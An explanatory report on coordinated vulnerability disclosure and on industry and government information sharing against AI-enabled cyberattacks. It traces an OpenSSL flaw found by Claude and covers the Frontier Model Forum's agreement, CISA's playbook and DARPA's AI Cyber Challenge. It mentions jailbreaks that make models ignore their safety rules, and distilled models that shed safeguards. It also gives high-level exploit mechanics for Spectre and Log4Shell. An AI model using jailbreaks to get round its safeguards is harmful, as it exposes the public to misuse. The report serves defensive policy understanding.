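# Industry and government coordination against AI-enabled cyberattacks

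## Software flaws and the organisations that handle them

AI developers, software companies and governments work together against AI-enabled cyberattacks by trying to find and fix weak points in computer systems before attackers get in. Many of these weak points are software flaws. AI models now find such flaws faster and more cheaply than people can, and both attackers and defenders can use them. Most of the organisations that handle software flaws are much older than the models, and they built their procedures when finding a serious flaw usually took an expert a long time.

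A *flaw*, or vulnerability, is a mistake in software, hardware or a protocol (the rules by which machines exchange data) that an attacker can use. Many bugs don't qualify. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the main public list of flaws, a weakness counts only if someone can exploit it to harm a product's confidentiality (by reading data), integrity (by altering data) or availability (by putting the system out of action).

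An *exploit* is a working method of using a flaw to break into or damage a system. A *maintainer* is the company or group of volunteers responsible for a piece of software, and a *patch*, or fix, is a change the maintainer makes to remove a flaw. A *zero-day* is a flaw that attackers can use before the maintainer has a fix, so even careful users have no patch to install.

Most researchers now report a flaw to the maintainer privately first and publish only after a fix or an agreed deadline, a practice called *coordinated disclosure*. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has brokered such disclosures since 1988. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* reduces the process to two questions that everyone involved keeps asking: What should I do about this? Who else needs to know, and when?

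Organisations also exchange information about attackers and attacks through other channels. Suppose a criminal gang breaks into a bank through a flaw in its email software. A *flaw report* describes the mistake in the software and goes privately to the maintainer, who can correct it for every user. *Threat information* covers the addresses the gang attacks from, the tools it leaves behind and the kind of firm it targets. Other banks need this most, and they get it from security companies, government agencies and information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), member organisations where firms in one industry warn each other. An *incident report* records the break-in at this bank, when it happened and the damage it did. The bank sends it to its regulators and perhaps to the police. Other banks want the gang's addresses within the hour, but publishing the flaw that quickly would let other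 gangs exploit it.

### One flaw, from discovery to installation

OpenSSL is a free encryption library that much of the internet's software relies on. In June 2026 its maintainers fixed a flaw, publicly numbered CVE-2026-45447, in the part that checks signed emails. OpenSSL (2026) warned that a specially made message could crash a program and might, in some settings, let an attacker run code on the machine. The organisations that handled the flaw published enough dates to trace most of the process.

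An AI model discovered this flaw. Anthropic runs its Claude models over open-source software to look for flaws, and its own file on this one, *ANT-2026-AYWQW7P2*, dates the discovery to 28 March 2026. Computing power is the main limit on this step. The step produces a candidate, which is a model's claim that something is wrong and may be mistaken.

The next step is *triage*, which means checking whether the flaw is real and how serious it is. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce each flaw, rate it and write the report for the maintainer. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) calls this human review the rate-limiting step and says that it and its partners have confirmed many flaws that they have not yet had the capacity to report. A firm called Calif confirmed that the OpenSSL candidate was real and rated its severity as high. Anthropic also sends some findings to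 maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. These may include false alarms, so the maintainers do the triage themselves.

Calif reported the flaw privately to OpenSSL. OpenSSL dates the report to 27 April, a month after the discovery, but Anthropic gives 28 May. OpenSSL's date is much more likely to be right, because OpenSSL reserved a public number for the flaw on 12 May, according to the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-45447* (2026), and the Linux company Red Hat knew about the flaw by 27 May. The date matters for judging how quickly maintainers respond, because OpenSSL took 43 days to ship a fix by its own date but 12 by Anthropic's.

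OpenSSL has a standing team to receive such reports. Many maintainers do not, and CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes companies, often small or new to the internet, that are unprepared for a report from a stranger. A finder who gets no answer, or whose flaw affects many companies' products, can turn to CERT/CC. It coordinates these cases on VINCE, a web platform sponsored by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to CERT/CC's *VINCE*, anyone can file a report there, with or without an account. CERT/CC generally aims to publish a flaw 45 days after it first tries to contact the company, even if the company doesn't respond.

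Igor Ustinov's repair for OpenSSL removed only three lines of code and added six, but the project had to prepare fixed releases for seven version lines of the library. It shipped them together with repairs for more than ten other flaws. OpenSSL also gives makers of operating systems about two weeks' private notice, so that they can have their own updates ready on release day. Under its *Security Policy*, as it stood in October 2026, the project tries to keep a high-severity flaw private for no more than a month when it controls the timing, but this one stayed private for longer. Less serious flaws can wait far longer. The same batch of fixes included one for a low-severity flaw that a researcher had reported on 30 January. CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely with every party that knows and every week that passes.

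On 9 June OpenSSL released the fixed versions and published the *CVE record*, the public identifier and description of a single flaw. The identifier ensures that two companies discussing CVE-2026-45447 mean the same flaw. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is an international programme, funded by CISA, that authorises CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to issue the records. Software companies, open-source projects, research groups and national response teams can all become CNAs. OpenSSL is one, so it could number its own flaw. Other maintainers may have to apply to a CNA and wait. Some, as Anthropic notes, release a fix without publishing an advisory, and users may then not learn that the update matters for security.

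Scores came next, and they disagreed. Companies with hundreds of fixes waiting use severity scores to decide which to install first, most often on a ten-point scale called CVSS. The evening the record came out, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-45447* (2026), a page that tracks changes to the record, logged a 9.8, apparently from CISA. That counts as critical. By the next day CISA's score was 8.8, and Red Hat's was 8.1, both merely high. The gap comes from assumptions. CISA's 8.8 supposes an easy attack by someone who already has a basic account on the system, and Red Hat's 8.1 a difficult attack that needs no account. OpenSSL rated the flaw "High" in words and gave no number, because it thinks CVSS takes too little account of how many different ways people use the library. (Anthropic's dashboard lists the maintainer's rating as critical, which OpenSSL's own notice contradicts.)

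The US standards institute, NIST, runs the *National Vulnerability Database* (NVD), in which it adds severity scores and lists of vulnerable products to CVE records. It now does this only for records that meet certain criteria. NIST's *CVE-2026-45447* includes the list of versions, but in August Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45447* still showed no score from the NVD.

Then users had to install the fix, and most of them get OpenSSL as a component of something else. Red Hat's *Bug 2481898 (CVE-2026-45447)* (2026) lists updates for versions 9 and 10 of its operating system on 11 June, for version 8 on 16 June, and for several older releases under extended support in July. On 8 July the CVE Program record still listed versions 6 and 7, both past ordinary support, as vulnerable. It is mostly unknown when customers installed the fix after Red Hat's release dates, and Anthropic cautions that its own count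 of patched flaws does not guarantee that the patches are widely installed. The delay depends largely on the product. According to CERT/CC, a company that runs its software as an online service can often repair it for most customers quickly, but software on customers' own machines stays unrepaired until somebody acts, and some embedded devices need physical replacement.

Anthropic kept its technical account of the flaw private until 17 August, ten weeks after the fix, to give users time to install it. This gave partial protection at best, because anyone can compare the old and new OpenSSL code and work out what changed.

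The US government sets deadlines for civilian federal agencies to fix software flaws. CISA can order these agencies to install fixes, and it keeps the *KEV catalogue*, a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. On 10 June CISA (2026) issued a new directive that ranks flaws by risk. *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026) reports that agencies have three days to fix the most dangerous flaws. These are on exposed systems, are already being exploited, can be exploited automatically and can give an attacker full control. The OpenSSL flaw fell outside that group. CISA judged that it could give an attacker full control, but saw no exploitation and did not think attackers could automate an attack.

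### What each party can do

The OpenSSL case involved an AI developer, a security firm, a maintainer, an operating-system supplier and two US agencies. Other cases involve more parties. The table lists what each party can do that the others can't, or can't do nearly as well.

| Party | Its particular ability |
|---|---|
| Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models | They have the strongest flaw-finding models before anyone else, and they can spot and cut off customers who use those models for attacks. |
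| Cloud providers | They can repair a flaw in their own services for all customers at once, without waiting for each customer to act. |
| Chip makers | They can correct a processor's design, or issue low-level updates that work around a mistake in chips already sold. |
| Security vendors | Their products run inside many companies, so they see one attack in many places and can often block it before the customers have installed a fix. |
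| Maintainers | They know the code and can release the official fix. |
| Infrastructure operators, such as power companies and hospitals | They alone can decide when it is safe to stop a running system and update it. |
| CISA | It can order civilian federal agencies to install fixes by a deadline. It also funds the CVE programme and keeps the KEV catalogue. |
| NIST | It writes technical standards that both industry and government follow, and runs the NVD. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models. |
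| The National Security Agency (NSA) | It spies on foreign attackers and can learn of their methods before victims do. It also sets encryption requirements for the government's most sensitive systems. |
| The US Treasury | It is the lead federal department for the security of the financial sector, and it can impose financial sanctions on attackers. |
| CERT/CC | It sells no competing product and regulates nobody, so rival companies can accept it as a go-between. |

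A cloud provider that finds a flaw in its own service can write and install the fix itself. Almost everyone else has to hand the work to another organisation at some point, and each handover can delay the fix.

### Why cheaper discovery strains the chain

A developer can set a model to search hundreds of projects for flaws at the same time, and can expand the search by buying more computing power. The later steps are harder to scale. Someone has to reproduce each flaw and judge whether it matters in the way people actually use the software. A maintainer who understands the code then has to fix it without breaking the programs that depend on it, and volunteer projects don't gain volunteers just because they receive more reports. Installing the fix is probably the hardest step to speed up, because it depends on separate decisions by many operators, some of whom can't easily take their systems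 offline.

AI can help with some of this work. Claude suggested two repairs in its report on the OpenSSL flaw, but Ustinov's fix does not exactly follow either one. OpenSSL still had to prepare the releases and warn the operating-system makers.

As flaws become easier to find, more people also find the same ones. Between 12 March and 28 May, four people, one of them at Anthropic, each reported another flaw in OpenSSL's June notice. The flaw was real, but OpenSSL had to read all four reports to learn that three were repeats. A week after the release, the project changed its policy to ask for one flaw per email, as the developer Mráz (2026) recorded in *Address some of the issues with the security policy*.

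Duplicate reports give maintainers more to read, but the worse problem is that an attacker could find the same flaw. That flaw stayed private for almost three months, and in that time three more people found and reported it. An attacker would have kept it secret and had a zero-day until 9 June. Coordinated disclosure relies on nobody hostile finding the flaw while the maintainer works on it, which becomes less likely as searching gets easier. Other flaws are also waiting to be fixed. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers and knew of fixes for 629, though some of the reports were only days old.

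## 1988 to 2022: How firms and governments came to share software flaws

The arrangements that carried information about the OpenSSL flaw from Anthropic to Red Hat's customers took more than thirty years to build. Governments and companies added most of them after something went wrong.

### Institutions built after failures

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine across the early internet. The Morris worm exploited flaws in common network software and guessed passwords. It hit about 6,000 computers, according to Claims Journal (2015). Programmers at several universities analyzed the worm within days, but they had no agreed way to reach one another or the sites that needed help.

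Two officials at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, soon sent its head a confidential memo. They proposed a round-the-clock team called the National Computer Infection Action Team, according to Communications of the ACM. DARPA accepted the idea but not the name, and set up the Computer Emergency Response Team, now CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon. In its announcement, DARPA (1988) argued that the internet contained too many kinds of machine for any single organisation to keep the necessary experts on staff. The new team would know which experts to call and would coordinate their work, but it could not order anyone to act.

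In 1997 a presidential commission reported that power, telephone and banking systems had come to depend on linked computers, which exposed them to new kinds of attack. Private firms owned most of these systems, so the government needed their help to find out who was attacking them. A presidential directive of May 1998 therefore encouraged each industry to set up its own information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), as *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes. Banks opened theirs in 1999.

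The CVE list solved a naming problem. In the late 1990s every security product had its own names for flaws, and a company that ran two scanners often couldn't tell whether two warnings referred to the same flaw. David Mann and Steven Christey of MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, proposed a common list in January 1999. MITRE published the first version that September, with 321 entries.

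In November 2018 Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) out of a Department of Homeland Security office called the National Protection and Programs Directorate. The directorate had long handled civilian cybersecurity, but its leaders complained that its name meant nothing to the companies whose help they wanted. Its work became more prominent after hackers stole the records of more than 21 million people from the government's personnel office, a theft discovered in 2015, and after Russia interfered in the 2016 election. Becoming an agency gave it a clearer name and higher standing, but few new powers over private firms.

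Two years later the security company FireEye, while investigating a breach of its own network, found that Russian intelligence had hidden a back door in updates from the software maker SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers had installed the updates, including several federal departments. The government learned of the campaign because FireEye chose to report it. In August 2021 CISA launched the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a voluntary partnership whose first members included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, AT&T, Verizon and several security companies. Earlier programmes had mostly shared warnings, but CISA wanted to draw up plans with these companies before the next attack.

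### Why a firm may keep quiet

A voluntary system works only if firms have a reason to contribute. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) used a simple model of two firms to examine whether firms do. Each firm chooses how much to spend on security to minimise its total cost, which is that spending plus its expected loss from break-ins. When one firm shares what it has learned, part of its spending also protects the other.

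To illustrate the simplest version of the model, suppose two banks would each spend $100,000 a year if they worked alone. If they agree to share half of what they learn, each can cut its spending to about $67,000 and stay as well protected as before, because it also gets half the benefit of the other bank's $67,000.

Now suppose the first bank stops sharing but still receives what the second bank shares. The second bank gets nothing in return and has to go back to spending $100,000. The first bank gets half the benefit of that larger sum, so it needs to spend only $50,000, which saves it another $17,000. The second bank then has no reason to keep sharing, and if it stops too, both will spend $100,000 again.

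Sharing costs nothing in this model, but a firm holds back because its partner will spend less on security once it has the firm's information, and will then have less to offer in return. Gordon and colleagues also assume that a firm gains nothing when a competitor suffers a break-in. Real firms may gain customers that way, and they worry about lawsuits and bad publicity if they admit to a break-in of their own. Congress tried to ease the legal worries with a 2015 law. Some sharing still happens that the model rules out, probably because members of an ISAC deal with each other for years and can notice who never contributes, while the model's firms make their choice only once.

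Sharing can also leave a firm slightly easier to break into. In one of the paper's examples, a firm that receives information cuts its own security spending so far that its chance of a break-in rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off, because it saves more on security than it expects to lose from the added risk, but a government that wants fewer break-ins might see this as a worse result.

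The paper's remedy is to charge each member for the others' losses and give it a fixed payment in return, so that every member gains from protecting the others. The organisation running the scheme would need to know each member's losses and chance of a break-in, which firms are unlikely to reveal. The ISACs had no such scheme in 2003, and firms chose whether to join and report.

### What a deadline does

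A maintainer who receives a flaw report may take too long to fix the flaw. The software company pays for the repair, but its customers suffer most of the damage if attackers exploit the flaw first. In the 1990s, researchers who were tired of waiting published full details on mailing lists such as Bugtraq to force companies to act. CERT/CC adopted its 45-day limit as a compromise in 2000.

Arora, Telang and Xu analysed how long a coordinator such as CERT/CC should keep a software flaw secret in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). In their model, a company left to itself usually releases a patch later than would be best for society, and the coordinator can speed up the release by shortening the period of secrecy. If the coordinator shortens it too much, attackers learn the details before users have a patch.

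Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) estimated in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* that publishing a flaw makes a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If a company had a 2% chance of releasing a patch each day, publication would raise that to about 5% and cut the average wait from 50 days to 20.

Publishing a flaw in full also speeds up attackers. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), Mitra and Ransbotham compared flaws that researchers had published in full with flaws disclosed through more limited channels. Attacks on the fully published flaws spread faster and reached more targets.

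Waiting for the patch doesn't remove the danger, because attackers can use the patch to find the flaw. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found that attacks fell when a company patched a flaw that was already public. When it patched a secret flaw, attacks jumped and then gradually declined, so users of that software may be in the most danger just after the patch comes out.

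### How often two people find the same flaw

Security researchers use the term *rediscovery* when someone independently finds a flaw already found by someone else, as happened with one of the OpenSSL flaws of June 2026. The best-known case is Heartbleed, a serious flaw that had been in OpenSSL for years when a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found it within days of each other in 2014.

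Rediscovery also matters to governments, which keep some flaws secret so that their spies can use them. US officials decide which ones to keep through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if rediscovery is rare enough, officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose a flaw from the NSA's collection.

Two studies in 2017 produced different estimates of how often separate parties find the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the RAND Corporation, obtained a private group's records of more than 200 zero-day exploits like those a government might hold. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws that the group was keeping secret. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined 2,679 mostly serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers,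 the Android phone system and OpenSSL, and counted those that more than one party had reported. The overall rate was 12.7%, with 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android.

Applied to 1,000 flaws that nobody has repaired, the estimates give these numbers.

| Estimate | Found by someone else after three months | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, one group's secret flaws | 9 | 58 |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 95 | 108 |
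| Herr and colleagues, Android | 202 | 219 |

The estimates in the three-month column matter more for coordinated disclosure, and they differ by a factor of ten or more. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the kind of flaw studied. The private group was looking for flaws that would stay useful, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that its methods differed from those of people who hunt for flaws to publish. Google's rewards attract crowds of researchers to Chrome and Android, and many of them use similar automated tools.

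The higher figures also contained errors. When the first version of the Harvard study came out in July 2017, The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported a rediscovery rate of 15% to 20%. Some of the apparent rediscoveries in Chrome were Google's testing software reporting the same flaw twice, and others were repeat reports from one person. Herr and colleagues checked the records by hand and lowered the rates for both browsers by about three percentage points.

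Even so, both studies probably miss many rediscoveries, because an attacker who finds a flaw doesn't report it. Ablon and Bogart could see only the finds that became public. Herr and colleagues could count duplicates only until the maintainer released a patch, so a flaw that stayed open for a year would have had more time to be rediscovered than most of theirs. Record-keeping is also poor. Only 2 of the 57 OpenSSL flaws in the data count as rediscovered, and Heartbleed is not one of them, because the project's records credit only the Google researcher.

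The Harvard figures are the better guide to flaws that AI models find in widely used open-source software, but they may well be too low. They date from a time when finding a serious flaw took more skill, and Herr and colleagues note that attackers, too, are more likely to get a tool that is widely available.

### Spectre and Meltdown: secrecy among large companies

On 1 June 2017 Jann Horn of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for software flaws, told Intel, AMD and Arm that programs could exploit their processors to read data that should be off limits. Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions they will need next and running them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the work leaves traces in its fast memory. A hostile program can recover data from those traces by timing reads from different memory locations.

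Researchers named the two kinds of attack Meltdown and Spectre. Meltdown affected mainly Intel chips and let an ordinary program read memory reserved for the operating system. Spectre affected designs from all three companies and caused other programs to expose their own data. Cloud providers had particular reason to worry because they run many customers' programs on the same processor. Here too, other researchers found the flaws independently, with two teams finding Meltdown and another group finding Spectre.

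No company could fix this alone. Chip makers had to write low-level updates, operating system makers had to change how their software handled memory, and cloud providers had to install the fixes on huge numbers of machines. Project Zero normally publishes after 90 days, but this time the companies agreed to stay silent until 9 January 2018, more than seven months after Horn's first report.

The companies almost kept the flaws secret until they planned to publish. But Linux developers work in public, and outsiders noticed them rushing through a major change that would slow computers down, with little explanation. On 26 December, an AMD engineer's note on a proposed Linux patch hinted at the reason. The technology site The Register pieced the story together on 2 January, and the companies published the next day.

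The largest cloud providers had used their advance notice to prepare. Amazon said on 3 January that it had already protected all but a small single-digit percentage of the machines it rents out. Many others were only starting this work. The developers of FreeBSD, a free operating system, had heard about the flaws in late December, and the developers of OpenBSD, a related system, had heard nothing. Smaller cloud companies such as Scaleway and OVH had to work out from public information what their larger competitors had known for months, and some of them shared what they learned with each other.

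Nobody had told CERT/CC either. Its first public notice advised users to replace their processors, which was impractical, and it soon changed the advice to installing updates. CERT/CC recalls that even its 2004 advice to try a different web browser was controversial.

Despite months of preparation, some of Intel's updates made computers restart unexpectedly, and on 22 January the company asked customers to stop installing them.

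Two days later, leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to Intel, AMD, Arm, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They asked who had proposed the secrecy and when each company had told the government's response team, US-CERT. They also asked whether anyone had considered how the secrecy might affect critical infrastructure and companies outside the group. Intel answered that it had not told US-CERT before the news broke because it had no sign that anyone was exploiting the flaws. By then The Wall Street Journal had reported that Intel had warned some Chinese customers early, including Lenovo, so the Chinese government might have known about the flaws before the US government did. Senators took up the same complaint at a hearing in July.

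Intel had reason to tell few others about the flaws, since the information could leak. A company may also hesitate to tell a government about an unrepaired flaw that its spies could use. But these concerns don't explain why CERT/CC, which had coordinated disclosures for almost thirty years, learned of the flaws only when the public did. The companies that already knew decided whom to tell, and no US law gave that decision to anyone else.

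### Log4Shell: a flaw buried in other products

When a flaw in Log4j was disclosed in December 2021, many organisations did not know whether they were using the software, whereas the companies dealing with Spectre and Meltdown had at least known which products needed repair.

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to keep a log of events, such as failed sign-ins. Volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation maintain it. In 2013 they accepted a feature that let Log4j look up information on other machines while it wrote a log entry. An attacker could therefore type specially crafted text into a field such as a sign-in box or a game's chat window, and when the program logged the text, Log4j would fetch code from the attacker's machine and run it. The flaw, nicknamed Log4Shell, received the maximum severity score of 10.

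Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud, reported the flaw privately to Apache on 24 November 2021. The volunteers were still preparing a release when someone published a working exploit on 9 December. Apache put out a fix the next day, but it was incomplete, and three more updates followed that month.

The fix was hard to install because Log4j was often built into other products, which could themselves be components of larger ones. A hospital could depend on it without anyone there having heard of it. Most organisations had no list of the components in their software, so they had to search their systems or wait for each supplier to check. CISA published a shared list of affected products and exchanged findings with large companies through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, then four months old. On 17 December, CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to find exposed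 systems and repair or disconnect them within days.

The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The US government had set up the Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, to study major incidents. One cabinet department told the Board that it had spent 33,000 hours on its response. The Board thought a review by people trained in security might have caught the flaw in 2013, but the volunteers who maintained Log4j lacked the resources for one. It expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or longer. It recommended, among other things, that suppliers provide lists of the components in their products and that industry and government spend more on the security of open-source software.

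The damage seemed smaller than many experts had feared. The Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, but it warned that nobody had good figures, because many organisations did not record such attacks and reporting them was largely voluntary. The damage may therefore have seemed small partly because of the quick response, luck or missing reports.

Under rules that took effect in September 2021, companies in China must tell the government about a flaw in their products within two days. After Alibaba reported Log4Shell to the software's maintainers, Chinese media reported that the industry ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because the company had not promptly informed the ministry. The Board found no evidence that China had used early knowledge of Log4Shell to attack anyone. But it worried that the rules could let the Chinese government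 learn of serious flaws before maintainers had fixed them, and that punishing Alibaba would discourage other researchers in China from reporting flaws to maintainers.

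## 2023 to 2025: First arrangements for attacks that use AI

Software makers, security companies and governments dealt with Log4Shell and the flaws before it. From 2023 they also needed help from the developers of large AI models, who might notice an attack before the victims did. Models could already help attackers with some of their work, but could not yet find many serious flaws. Over the next three years AI companies and the US government tried several ways of sharing what the developers knew.

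### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

AI developers launched the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in July 2023 to work on the safety of their most capable models. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. One of its original tasks was to build secure channels for sharing information about AI risks.

Lawyers and technical experts from the member companies spent about a year working out what they could share. Meanwhile the Forum tried out briefings. It alerted researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several *jailbreaks*, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules, and when OpenAI published reports on people who misused its models. In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

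Members may share three kinds of information under the agreement: weaknesses in AI models, such as jailbreaks; threats from people trying to break into or manipulate the models; and dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping to make biological weapons. The Forum calls the weaknesses "vulnerabilities", but the term doesn't include flaws in ordinary software. If Claude finds a flaw in OpenSSL, the flaw itself seems to fall outside the agreement, and Anthropic reports it to OpenSSL's maintainers as before. The agreement would cover the news that Claude has become good at finding such flaws.

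The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of shared information, all restricted to purposes related to safety or security. For example, if Microsoft's researchers discover a jailbreak that makes several companies' models write malicious software, they can send it to the people who build Google's defences. Google may then use the jailbreak to test its own models, train them to refuse, or look for customers who are already using it. Google may not use it for unrelated purposes, such as making its models more attractive to buyers.

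The restriction matters because the members compete with each other. An AI company may withhold details of what its model can do, or how it fails, because they might help a competitor build or sell a better one. Competitors who exchange information in private also risk breaking antitrust law. The Forum says that its legal and technical arrangements keep the exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust rules. But the full agreement isn't public, and an online commenter complained in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* that outsiders therefore can't find out whether or how anyone will enforce it.

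The agreement does not include governments, security companies, infrastructure operators or other AI developers, including xAI and all the Chinese companies. Members can still talk to the government separately, and many have voluntary arrangements with CAISI, NIST's testing centre. In February 2026 the Forum planned a trial with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still working on the trial and exploring how to share information with governments.

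These gaps limit what the agreement can do against attackers, who can switch to a model from a company outside it. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, described a related problem in *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), his testimony to a House subcommittee on 4 June. A company can train a new model on the answers of a stronger one, which passes on the stronger model's abilities but not its safeguards. If the company then publishes the new model, anyone can use it for attacks without a developer watching. Jailbreak warnings shared among six American companies will not stop someone using that model.

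There is little public evidence of how well the agreement works. By February 2026, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, improved safety procedures and information about security weaknesses. The Forum had also used shared material to prepare guidance on requests that could come from either a researcher or an attacker. In May it called the first year's results promising and said the exchanges had led to concrete improvements at member companies, but did not identify any of them.

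The Forum then had two opportunities to give more detail. On 14 May it spoke at a NIST workshop, using slides that NIST (2026) published under the same title as the Forum's paper on information sharing. Three weeks later Meserole testified to Congress. Neither the slides nor the written testimony gives the number of warnings members have exchanged, the time a warning takes to reach the other companies, or an example of an attack that a warning helped to stop. The Forum has good reasons to keep the jailbreaks themselves secret, but it could publish the number of warnings and the usual delay without giving attackers much help.

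At the workshop, the Forum mostly explained why it separates information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. Companies share information continuously and voluntarily. They report an incident to an authority after it happens, usually because a law requires it, and they respond to an incident by containing it and repairing the damage. The Forum takes no part in compulsory reporting. It argues that companies will say less to each other if their conversations can create a legal duty to report. Its members would prefer narrow reporting duties, but the worry is reasonable, since fear of legal trouble discouraged companies from sharing information long before AI.

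Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may tell one another under antitrust and export control law, and on when the government might have to publish information a company has shared voluntarily. He also thought improving existing channels would be faster than building new institutions.

Meserole also argued in his testimony that the hacking abilities of the models released in 2026 followed a trend visible for nearly two years, and that policymakers had known too little about it. The Forum's members had had a formal way to tell each other about dangerous abilities since March 2025, but the government was not part of it, and the companies' separate arrangements with officials apparently did not make up for its absence.

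### CISA's playbook

CISA had already asked AI companies to share information directly with the government. In January 2025, it published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, a guide for companies that build or use AI systems. CISA wrote it through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, the partnership it had used during Log4Shell, after running two practice exercises with companies and other agencies in 2024.

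The playbook asks companies to tell CISA about attacks on AI systems, weaknesses in those systems and suspicious activity that might affect others. It includes checklists so that a company under pressure doesn't leave out useful information. CISA wants to know what happened, how and when the company noticed, which systems and models the incident affected, and what technical traces the attacker left. The company can mark each piece of information to show how widely CISA may share it.

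In return, CISA promises to check the information, compare it with other sources, and warn organisations that may be in danger. It also offers to coordinate a response among companies and agencies. The 2015 sharing law can give some legal protection to companies that share information in the way it requires. But the playbook is voluntary for both sides, so a company that sends a report has no right to a useful answer.

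The playbook reaches more organisations than the Forum's agreement because hospitals and other users of an AI system can report problems, as can the company that built it. But both arrangements mainly cover attacks on AI systems. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's ordinary email server, the hospital may never learn that a model was involved, and the model's developer may be the only company that could tell the hospital.

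CISA also became less able to keep its promises because it lost many of its staff in 2025. The CVE programme nearly lost its funding the same year.

### The proposed information-sharing centre

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, or AI-ISAC. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, would set it up with CAISI and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a single industry, because the government thought AI threats affected every industry.

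A centre of this kind could fill a gap left by the Forum. If an AI developer saw someone using its model to attack power companies, it could tell the centre, and the government could then warn power companies that have no relationship with the developer.

The main objection was that such organisations already existed. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's own centre, responded to the plan with *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. It had an interest in the outcome, since a new centre might compete with it for members and attention. Even so, a bank's security staff already get warnings from several sources and may not want another, particularly if the AI-related attacks it describes call for the same defences as other attacks.

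The government shared some of this concern. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that officials didn't want to duplicate what private companies might already have, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The plan was still a draft memo with several options, and Andersen knew of no date for opening the centre. He also wanted to design it well enough that the industry would not feel a need to create a separate group later. When he spoke, the Forum's members had been sharing information for almost a year.

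CISA was also still designing a replacement for the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, the government's 2006 framework for working with infrastructure companies. Andersen said the old framework had never focused explicitly on cybersecurity. Both the new centre and the new framework were unfinished just before AI models began to find many more flaws.

Later in 2026 the administration focused on other bodies. In July it announced a clearinghouse for flaws found by AI, and by October it had a White House task force on AI security. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible role in the task force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026), experts told Geller that without CISA the group might have trouble working with the critical infrastructure companies that the proposed centre was meant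 to serve.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

While these officials discussed how to share warnings, DARPA was paying for tools to find and repair software flaws. It ran a two-year competition called the AI Cyber Challenge with ARPA-H, the government's agency for advanced health research. Teams had to build systems that could both find and repair flaws without human help. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donated access to their models, and Microsoft and the Open Source Security Foundation gave expert advice. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final, and DARPA announced the results on 8 August 2025.

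The organisers took real open-source programs, including the network tool Wireshark and the Log4j library, and planted 63 flaws in them. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, drawing on past cases, so that the models could not reproduce answers from their training data. Some tasks required a system to search a whole program, and others only a recent change. The systems ran on their own for about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on AI models, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the fullest study of the competition.

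A system earned up to two points for an input that proved a flaw was real, for example by crashing the program, and up to six for a repair. The organisers gave more for repairs because maintainers benefit most from them. A system could also earn up to one point for judging whether another tool's warning was correct, and up to seven for correctly linking its findings about the same flaw. Late answers earned as little as half the points, and a high share of wrong answers reduced the score.

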